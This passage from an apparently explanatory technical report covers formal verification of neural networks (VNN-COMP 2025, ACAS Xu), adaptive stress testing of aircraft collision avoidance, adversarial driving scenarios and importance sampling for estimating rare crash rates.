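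Later tools are much faster. In the 2025 competition, organisers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved every case, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. For property 1, Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per proved network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, typically took about eight seconds, of which about six were apparently start-up time.

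If the organisers listed the cases in the order of the properties, α,β-CROWN also showed in under seven seconds that property 7 is false. The network sometimes outputs a strong turn even though the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds. Newer hardware explains part of the speed-up, but probably not most of it. A tool called nnenum solved all 186 cases without a graphics processor, most of them in one to three seconds.

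### The 2025 verification competition

The competition, known as VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition. Each case consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The entrants voted on the benchmarks, which are sets of related cases. Sixteen benchmarks had the support of at least half the entrants and formed the regular track, and nine others formed an extended track. Besides ACAS Xu, the benchmarks included image classifiers, malware detectors, learned controllers and a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last.

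A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and no answer scored zero. A guess therefore raised a tool's expected score only if it had a more than 93.75% chance of being correct. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum of 1,600 in the regular track.

| Tool | Score | Share of 2,699 cases solved | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, tolerant check |
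|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 90% | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 78% | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69% | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 41% | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53% | 55 | 437 |

The scores and shares come from the strict check. The entrants chose the benchmarks, and 1,080 of the 2,699 cases concern two small sentence classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 128 units, so the winner's 95% is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on an industrial network. α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of 200 cases with medium-sized image classifiers.

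Judging the answers was difficult because nobody knows the correct answer to most cases in advance. Organisers can usually detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues checked the counterexamples in two ways. The strict check required a counterexample to violate the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers reran it. The tolerant check also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth.

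The strict check gave credit for contradictory answers. Among the 200 image cases, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 cases counted as both proved and violated. Under the tolerant check, 19 of NNV's proofs became errors and its score on that benchmark fell from 100 to 0. For large networks, NNV's developers had added a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

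In another benchmark, SoundnessBench, the designers hid a counterexample in each of 50 cases. NeuralSAT still claimed proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18, and all of these claims earned points under the strict check. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples.

SobolBox makes errors because it samples inputs and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. It is a falsification tool, and failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. In one benchmark, which used the 3-SAT construction to produce 100 networks with known answers, three tools solved all 100, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

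### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases on VGG-16 and proved the property in 17 of them. But some of those cases allowed only a single pixel to change, so the size of the network is a poor measure of the strength of the result.

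Smaller networks can be much harder to verify. Two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had only about 70,000 weights each. α,β-CROWN solved 62.5% of the cases on them, though this figure is lower because the designers had removed the easiest cases. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but leaves more ReLUs undecided. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of those cases, and the next best tool solved 35%. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function.

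Carmakers seldom publish the sizes of their perception networks, so direct comparison is difficult. Widely used public object detectors often have tens of millions of weights, fewer than VGG-16, so the number of weights is probably not the main gap. A full high-definition colour frame contains 6.2 million input values, while the largest input in the competition had 1.2 million. On the benchmark with that input, the tools found counterexamples rather than proofs in all six cases. For a benchmark based on YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, the designers shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels and replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network.

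### Robustness and safety

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five points. At three points, they proved it was robust for δ = 0.1, the largest value they tried, and one of these proofs took four hours. At the other two, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found counterexamples at 0.05.

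Local robustness rules out one kind of failure near chosen inputs, but it doesn't show that the network's labels are right or that the system is safe. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust but misses every pedestrian. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The regions checked are also often tiny, such as camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre in a benchmark for indoor robots.

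One remedy is to state properties in physical terms, as with the ACAS Xu networks, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Pixels have no such meaning, so some researchers put a second network, which generates an image from a few numbers, in front of the one they want to check. In one competition benchmark, those numbers are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values for other variation in the scene. The verifier checks that the distance estimated from the image stays close to the distance given to the generator, and three tools solved all 21 cases. A property about distance is much more relevant to safety than one about pixels, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

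Katz and colleagues also describe global robustness, which compares two copies of a network on any pair of nearby inputs. This check does not depend on chosen points, but it doubles the number of ReLUs and widens the input region, and they managed it only for small networks.

### A proved network in a closed loop

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single advisory at a single moment. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories prevents collisions. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every two seconds. The aircraft turns six degrees one way and six degrees back, and keeps flying roughly towards the intruder. Property 3 holds throughout, because the advisory is never "clear of conflict".

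Closed-loop reachability analysis addresses this by following sets of encounters through time. It starts with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds. A network verifier determines which advisories could have the best score somewhere in that set. For each of them, the equations of motion give a new set that contains every possible state at the next decision. If none of the sets touches the collision zone, the whole loop is safe from every state in the original set.

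The amount of computation can grow quickly. If two advisories remain possible at each of 20 decisions, the analysis may have to follow about a million branches. Each computed set is also slightly larger than the true set, and the excess can grow until the analysis reports collisions that could never happen. Smaller starting sets reduce the excess, but there are more of them to check.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, divided the states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original networks led to a collision. The result applies to an early prototype, not to the tables, but it shows that proofs about single advisories did not guarantee that the system would avoid collisions.

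To avoid following long sequences of advisories, Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on the ACAS X tables that identified regions where collisions cannot occur. An analysis of the aircraft's motion would establish which advisories are safe in which regions, and a network verifier would then prove that the network always chooses one of them. Such a proof would still depend on assumptions about the pilot and the intruder. Other researchers build the equations of motion into the network they verify, for example to check learned Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system is stable. Xiang and colleagues considered it unrealistic to verify every part of an autonomous system and saw more promise in monitoring it while it runs.

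### Rounding

Verifiers usually prove theorems about real numbers, while computers work with rounded ones. Take the function

y = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸, for x between 0 and 1

In exact arithmetic, y equals x. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, representable numbers near 10⁸ are eight apart, so adding x to 10⁸ changes nothing and y is always 0. A proof in exact arithmetic that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5 would be correct, but the property would not hold on the machine. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors matter whenever a property holds or fails by a narrow margin.

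In the competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they introduced the tolerant check. They had not seen this in earlier editions.

A verifier can also make arithmetic errors. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. The 2017 proofs are therefore slightly uncertain, although the later tools that solved all 186 cases agree with one another.

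Sound floating-point analysis removes this source of error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense. The tolerant check counted two of its answers as wrong, but these may not be real errors, because a property that holds by less than a millionth would produce the same result. To cover the deployed network too, the limits must allow for rounding in the network's own calculations, in whatever order the hardware performs them.

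A simpler protection against rounding error is to prove a slightly stricter property than the one required, with a margin larger than the largest possible error. This works well for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, but the margin has to grow with the number of operations, and a larger margin makes the proof harder to find.

Katz and colleagues also proposed that verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. Such a check would catch errors in the verifier, including false proofs like those in SoundnessBench. If the checked proof is about real numbers, the rounding in the aircraft's computer still needs separate analysis.

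## Searching for failures with reinforcement learning

When a closed-loop system is too large to prove safe, engineers can put the real collision avoidance software into a simulator, fly two simulated aircraft towards each other and see how close they come. But a mature safety system rarely fails, so random simulation mostly produces uneventful flights.

Adaptive stress testing, a method developed by Lee and colleagues, looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Searching for any crash at all isn't much use, because a crash is nearly always possible. They give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid.

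### A reward for likely failures

The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each time step, a reinforcement learner picks the disturbances x, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's next control movement, and the simulator computes the next state. A disturbance model p(x | s) states how likely each disturbance is in state s. The learner's total reward for one simulation is

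Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if it ends in a failure

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not

Here R is a fixed bonus, which can be zero, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the simulation came to a failure. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues use the distance at closest approach.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a failure, the most likely one earns the highest reward. Suppose R is zero and a simulation has three steps. A failure that needs three disturbances with probability 0.1 each scores −6.9. If one of them has probability 0.01 instead, the score falls to −9.2. A flight without a failure, with three disturbances of probability 0.5 each and a miss distance of 500 feet, scores −502. The reward is therefore higher for any failure than for a clear miss, and higher for a likely failure than for an unlikely one,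 but a more severe failure earns nothing extra.

The miss distance is optional, but it speeds up the search considerably. Without it, all harmless flights would receive the same penalty, which would give the learner no information about which ones came closer to failure.

### Testing a black box through its random numbers

The FAA gave Lee and colleagues ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires observing the state, and some search methods also require setting it.

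Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling only the simulator's random numbers. A computer produces "random" numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same results. The learner picks one seed per time step. The simulator uses it to draw the disturbances, then returns how likely those disturbances were, whether a failure occurred and the miss distance. To return to an earlier moment, the program restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there.

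The learner is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed. At a point s in the tree, it follows the seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

where Q is the average total reward from that choice onwards, N counts earlier visits and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has seldom tried. On reaching a new point, the program finishes the simulation with random seeds and updates Q along the path. Because the supply of seeds is practically endless, a rule limits how fast new ones enter the tree. With the settings for ACAS X, a point visited 100 times has about 25 branches.

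Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so this search cannot improve a gust by making it slightly weaker. It can only draw new ones, which puts it at a disadvantage in the road-vehicle study below.

### The ACAS X stress tests

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the airliner variant, during its development. They used a statistical model of US air traffic to draw 100 starting situations likely to lead to a near mid-air collision between two aircraft. Both aircraft carried ACAS X. The sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The learner controlled the pilots' turns and speed throughout, and their climbs and descents whenever they were not responding to an advisory.

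The search ran 2,000 simulations from each of the 100 starting situations and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the learner was guiding the pilots towards near collisions.

Lee and colleagues sorted the 18 collisions by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's delay. ACAS X may tell the upper aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot responds, that aircraft is the lower one and climbs into the other's path. ACAS X may then reverse the advisory, but the pilot's next delay uses up the remaining time. Other collisions involved high turn rates, which quickly shorten the time to closest approach. In one of these, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast.

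In another group of cases, pilots manoeuvred hard against the advisory during the delay and then complied. ACAS X resolved most of these, and only very aggressive manoeuvres led to a collision. In other cases, level aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another aircraft just as they were about to pass. Most of the collisions had several causes.

Lee and colleagues considered many of these situations extremely rare in operation and did not conclude that ACAS X needed changing to deal with them. Making it intervene earlier would prevent some of the collisions, but pilots would get more advisories on flights where nothing was wrong.

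The tests with three aircraft found something closer to a design fault. The search produced collisions in 25 of 100 starting situations, with 1,000 simulations each. In some of these, ACAS X instructed all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. This happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The development team already knew about this problem, and the TCAS team was working on it too. This is fairly good evidence for the method, since the search found a real weakness without any hint of where to look.

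### Comparing a new system with an old one

A regulator replacing TCAS with ACAS X may care most about encounters that the old system handles safely and the new one does not. The differential version of adaptive stress testing searches for these by running two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system. The new system's outcome counts towards the reward as before, and the old system's counts with the opposite sign. The reward is therefore highest when the new system fails, the old one keeps the aircraft far apart, and both sequences of events are likely.

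Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS. These 28 came from ten starting situations. When the search instead looked for near mid-air collisions that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X, it found 39, from 22 starting situations. The number of starting situations is probably the better comparison, since paths from the same one may be nearly identical. Both comparisons favor ACAS X, as do large random simulations, in which it had 17 to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS.

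ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots unnecessary advisories. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and the late advisory left too little time to level off. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted earlier and kept the aircraft apart. In the reverse search, two aircraft under TCAS met almost head-on at the same altitude and crossed vertically three times, because the pilots carried out each instruction only after the situation had changed.

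One weakness of the comparison is that the same seed gives the same disturbances only while both simulations are in the same state. Once the two systems issue different advisories, the simulated pilots may also start to fly differently for other reasons, so some of the differences in outcome may be due to the pilots and not the advisories.

### Robustness-guided falsification

An older approach to falsification scores each simulation by its robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the requirement. The score is negative if the simulation violates the requirement, and an optimiser searches for the lowest score. If aircraft must stay 500 feet apart, a pass at 400 feet has a robustness of −100 and a collision has a robustness of −500.

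Falsification guided by robustness ranks a direct hit above a less direct collision, even if the direct hit requires a far stranger manoeuvre. Adaptive stress testing counts both as failures and ranks the likelier one higher. Before the first failure, the two methods are much more alike, because adaptive stress testing uses miss distance to guide the search, much as falsification uses robustness. Lee and colleagues also object that standard optimisers, such as the one in S-TaLiRo, ignore the step-by-step structure of a simulation. This objection does not apply to all falsification work, and they cite newer methods that use reinforcement learning or tree search.

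Robustness doesn't require a disturbance model. Engineers may not know how likely each disturbance is for a new kind of drone, but a list of severe failures would still be useful. Likelihood matters more once they have to decide which failures to fix first.

### A pedestrian crossing and deep reinforcement learning

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The learner controlled the pedestrians' movements and the amount of noise in the car's sensors. They tried both tree search and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network receives the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs these disturbances directly. The deep reinforcement learning version is no longer fully black-box, because the learner sees some of the simulator's state.

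They measured computation in simulated time steps. For tree search, they multiplied the average over 100 runs by 100 to estimate the computation needed to be confident in the result.

| Scenario | Tree search, one run | Tree search, 100 runs | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 4.9 million | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, further back | 18,500 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
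| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1.6 billion | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues state that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search. This holds for the first and last scenarios if all 100 runs are counted, but in the middle scenario it needed 43% as many. A single run of tree search took far fewer steps there, because the pedestrian only had to keep walking to be hit. Deep reinforcement learning does seem to have an advantage in the harder scenarios, though a smaller one than claimed.

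Deep reinforcement learning also found collisions that were more likely than those tree search found, partly because the most likely collisions need almost no sensor noise and tree search could not eliminate the noise. Each new seed added a little noise, which accumulated over 100 steps.

In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the result did not show how to improve the car. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. That would require writing another specification, a formal definition of blame.

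### Traffic from generative models

The pedestrians in this study follow a simple model in which, on average, they hold their course whatever the car does. Generative models trained on recorded traffic can produce more realistic behaviour, and researchers can then tune these models to cause failures.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes such a system, called ADV-0. It starts from a recorded traffic scene and a pretrained model that proposes several paths for another road user. For each path, a quick geometric calculation estimates J, the total reward that the tested driver would earn for safety, progress and comfort. ADV-0 then picks a path with a probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), so paths with a lower estimated reward are more likely to be chosen. A smaller value of the constant τ makes this preference stronger.

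ADV-0 also retrains the traffic model on pairs of paths, raising the probability of the more harmful path in each pair. This technique comes from work on tuning language models to human preferences. A penalty keeps the retrained model close to the original, so that the traffic stays plausible.

The yield is the share of generated scenes in which the tested driver collides:

| Source of the other road user's path | Rule-based driver | Learned driver |
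|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| CAT, an earlier generator | 43.1% | 36.8% |
| ADV-0 | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Heuristic attacker | 74.7% | 69.6% |

The paper claims that ADV-0 consistently outperforms its competitors, but the heuristic attacker caused far more collisions, and ADV-0's gain over CAT is modest. But a high collision rate is a poor goal in itself, because anyone can raise it by making the other road users behave absurdly. ADV-0 may be more useful for finding failures other than crashes, such as a car that stalls at a junction, because it targets the driver's whole reward.

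### Implausible failures

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, show that a learner can drive implausibly when its reward takes no account of plausibility. Their baseline learner drove a car and was rewarded for approaching and hitting the car under test. It accelerated at up to 10.6 metres per second squared, more than an object in free fall, while ordinary cars in the same simulator stayed below 2.1. The researchers also note that purely adversarial methods can produce oddities such as two cars colliding rear to rear.

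They then trained a second model to imitate human drivers and rewarded the learner for staying close to it. Over 2,000 simulations, the share that ended in a collision with the tested car fell from 63% to 42%. The remaining collisions are presumably more relevant, but the learner still accelerated at up to 6.3 metres per second squared, about three times the ordinary maximum. The penalty in ADV-0 and the log-likelihood in adaptive stress testing have the same purpose. All three methods measure plausibility as closeness to a model of normal behaviour, so the measure depends on how accurate that model is.

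### Dependence on the disturbance model

The disturbance model also determines which failures a search can find. In the ACAS X tests, every simulated pilot eventually obeyed the system's advisories, so the search could not have found a collision like the one over Überlingen, where pilots flew against an advisory. The simulator also left out traffic advisories, which warn pilots earlier, and Lee and colleagues think this made sudden blunders look more likely than they are.

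In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the software that turns a list of waypoints into a predicted flight path. An expert set the distribution of distances and directions between waypoints, and the wind distribution came from weather data. A failure was a predicted turn whose stated length differed by more than ten feet from the length implied by its geometry. Random sampling from these distributions produced five failures in 5,000 runs, while the same number of routes sampled from a database of real flight procedures produced none. The faults are genuine, but it is unclear how often a real flight plan would trigger them.

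Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) write in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that knowing the most likely failure is useful partly because its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. This holds only if the model of every actor is accurate and the search has found the true maximum, and they acknowledge that the search may find only a local maximum. The bound also applies to each failure separately, so it does little to limit the overall failure rate. For example, a million different failures, each with a probability of one in a billion, would add up to one in a thousand.

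### Finding one failure again and again

In the same 5,000 runs, adaptive stress testing produced 4,394 failures of the flight path software, compared with 24 for the cross-entropy method. But many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from one another. After about 500 runs, the search began to exploit failures it had already found. The 4,394 failures may therefore reflect only a few defects.

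The reward probably made this worse. Moss and colleagues wanted severe failures to count for more, so they allowed the miss distance d to be negative and multiplied the whole score, log p − d, by 100 for any failure. If log p is −60, a near miss with d = 10 scores −70, while a mild failure with d = −10 scores −5,000. As printed, the formula steers the search away from mild failures and towards a few severe ones.

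The method tends to find the same failure repeatedly, partly because a search for the single most likely failure is not rewarded for finding different ones. It helps to start the search from many situations, as in the ACAS X tests, and to group similar failures before counting them. Engineers can also fix the first defect and search again.

### What a search can prove

A failure found this way is easy to check, because anyone with the same software can use the list of seeds to replay the whole simulation and watch the aircraft converge. Nobody has to trust the learner, since bad training wastes computing time but can't produce a false report of a simulated collision. The replay doesn't show that the failure would happen outside the simulator, so engineers still have to judge whether the simulator's models are realistic.

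A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. In the 82 ACAS X encounters where the search found no collision, Lee and colleagues could not say whether none was possible or the search had missed it. Longer searches kept finding more collisions, which suggests that a collision was possible in some of the 82.

Enough independent random tests without a failure put a statistical limit on the failure probability, as they do for a frozen network. An adaptive search gives no such limit, because each simulation depends on the earlier ones and the learner does not draw from the distribution that the system will meet in service. If the search finds no failures, that result is only as convincing as the method's record of finding failures in similar systems, and even then nobody can quantify how much confidence it justifies.

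### Retraining on the failures

If the system under test is itself learned, developers can use the failures as training examples. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) did this for a learned car-following controller in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*. Each scenario specifies the starting speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the front car's target speed. After each round of training, a search looks for scenarios with a dangerously short time to collision and stores them in a library. In the next round, half the training scenarios come from the library, with recent ones favoured. Dagdanov and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions after several rounds.

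ADV-0 alternates in the same way between improving the traffic model and improving the driver. The paper tested the resulting drivers in five environments, four of them with traffic designed to cause failures, and averaged the results over six training algorithms. Drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24% of scenes, compared with 32% for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. They also did better against attackers they had not met in training, which suggests they had learned more than how to avoid one opponent. They still crashed in 16% of scenes with ordinary recorded traffic, so these research models are far from fit for the road.

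Developers need new evidence after any retraining. Replaying the stored failures shows whether the network still fails in those scenarios, but only a new search can show whether it now fails in others.

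## Estimating rare failure rates with learned test traffic

A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs to know how often it will fail, and can't work that out from the failures a search happens to find. The direct method is to run the system in ordinary conditions and count its failures, but this takes impractically long for a very safe system.

### The burden of plain testing

The rule for testing a frozen network also applies to a whole system. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need about 3/p independent trials without a failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that means about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing, or 340,000 years. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7/p trials in total.

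Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the early 1990s, examines several ways to avoid the long testing needed to measure very low failure rates, and rejects them. Testing many copies at once is still too slow. If the requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running continuously would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, also require too much testing. For one experimental program, the fitted model predicted that the failure rate would reach the required level only after 23 bugs had been removed, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

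Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the probability that two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But different programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If the true rate of joint failures in a system were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably produce none, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 300.

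The argument does not cover every program. One that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing cannot be shortened like that of the once-a-day program.

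The targets for cars are less strict, but the distances are still enormous. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rates for human drivers in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to support different claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
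| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if none occur in testing) | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the shortest distance in the deaths column and about 500 years for the longest. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but large numbers of the cars would then be on public roads before the test was finished.

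### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by making dangerous events common and then correcting for it. Let x stand for all the disturbances in one test, such as the manoeuvres of the surrounding cars. P(x) is its natural probability, and I(x) is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Testers draw x from a different distribution q, the sampler, and compute

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

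The ratio P/q is the weight of a test. Suppose a car crashes whenever another driver cuts in sharply, and only then, and that this happens in one test in a million. If the sampler makes it happen in one test in ten, each crash has a weight of 0.00001. A thousand tests then produce about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Each x comes up with probability q(x) and contributes I(x)P(x)/q(x), so q cancels and the average is Σ I(x)P(x), the true crash rate. This requires q(x) > 0 for every x that can occur naturally and leads to a crash. If the sampler can never produce a crash that occurs naturally, the estimate leaves it out.

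An ideal sampler would produce only crashes, in proportion to their natural probabilities, but building one would require already knowing all the crashes. A practical sampler must keep the weights from varying too much. A test involves many decisions, and its weight is the product of their probability ratios. If a sampler doubled the probability of the manoeuvre it chose at each of 100 time steps, the test's weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a few tests with larger weights would dominate the average.

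### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to act as the sampler. They first built simulated traffic from large sets of recorded driving. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding car draws an acceleration or a lane change from probabilities that match the recordings. At dangerous moments, the network sets the probability that the car that most threatens the car under test makes a particular hostile manoeuvre. The other cars keep their natural behaviour, so their ratios equal 1 and the weights stay manageable.

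Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because crashes are too rare to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted every moment when the surrounding cars' choices don't affect the chance of a crash, and joined the rest together. On average, this doesn't change what the network learns. Training adjusts the network's probabilities π(a | s) by averaging Q(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. If Q(s, a) has the same value v for every action in a state, the average for that state is v · Σ∇π(a | s). Since the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to zero, so the state contributes only noise.

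The researchers identified the moments that matter using a deliberately cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. In a preliminary experiment, they let the network control the eight nearest cars and rewarded it only for causing crashes. Deleting the other moments removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, in one case by having three cars box in the car under test, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

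Causing as many crashes as possible does not give the best estimate of a crash rate, so the main experiment needed a different reward. The variance of one weighted test is the average of I(x) · (P(x)/q(x))² under q, minus the square of the true crash rate. The true rate is fixed, so only the first term matters. Feng and colleagues collected the training data with another sampler, b, which never changes, and gave each test the reward

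r(x) = − I(x) · P(x)/q(x) · P(x)/b(x)

The average of this reward over tests from b equals the first term of the variance with its sign reversed. The reward is zero for a test without a crash and negative for a test with one. The penalty is large if q makes that crash too rare, so the network learns to make such crashes more common.

### From 190 million tests to 91,000

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway in each test. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed in a fraction μ = 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of tests. Feng and colleagues set a target for the relative half-width, which is half the width of the 90% confidence interval divided by the estimate. They wanted it to be 0.3. For n ordinary tests, it is about

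1.645 / √(nμ)

where nμ is the expected number of crashes. Setting this equal to 0.3 gives nμ ≈ 30, so n ≈ 30 / (1.58 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸ tests, which is the number they report. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles come from the same formula, with 1.96 for 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.2.

With the learned traffic, 9.1 × 10⁴ tests were enough on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The crash rate rose about 20,000-fold, to 3.21 × 10⁻³, but the number of tests fell by less because the crashes have unequal weights. It took about 290 of them to match the precision of 30 ordinary crashes.

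| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These counts appear to leave out the training simulations, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the trained traffic also worked for a second simulated car without retraining, so testers may be able to train it once and use it to test several systems.

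To check the estimate from learned traffic, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary tests, and the two estimates agreed. But at the measured rate, 234 million tests contain only about 37 crashes, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 27%. A type of crash that makes up 5% of the total would have occurred about twice. The agreement therefore makes it unlikely that the learned traffic missed a large share of crashes, though the comparison could not have shown whether it missed a small share.

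For the track tests, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove around two otherwise empty test tracks in Michigan, while a simulator tracked its position and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The reductions look far larger than in simulation, but Feng and colleagues had switched to a simpler traffic model because they expected the full one to require around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with its own sensors, so the measured crash rates leave out perception errors.

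### Crashes that the sampler misses

The fixed sampler b makes the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise lets the traffic behave naturally. Feng and colleagues also tried an "on-policy" variant, in which the network learned from tests it generated itself. This variant seemed to improve during training because it produced more and more crashes, but its final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The network gets no penalty for a crash it never generates. It can even increase its reward by avoiding the crashes with the largest weights, which matter most to the estimate, because every crash reduces its reward.

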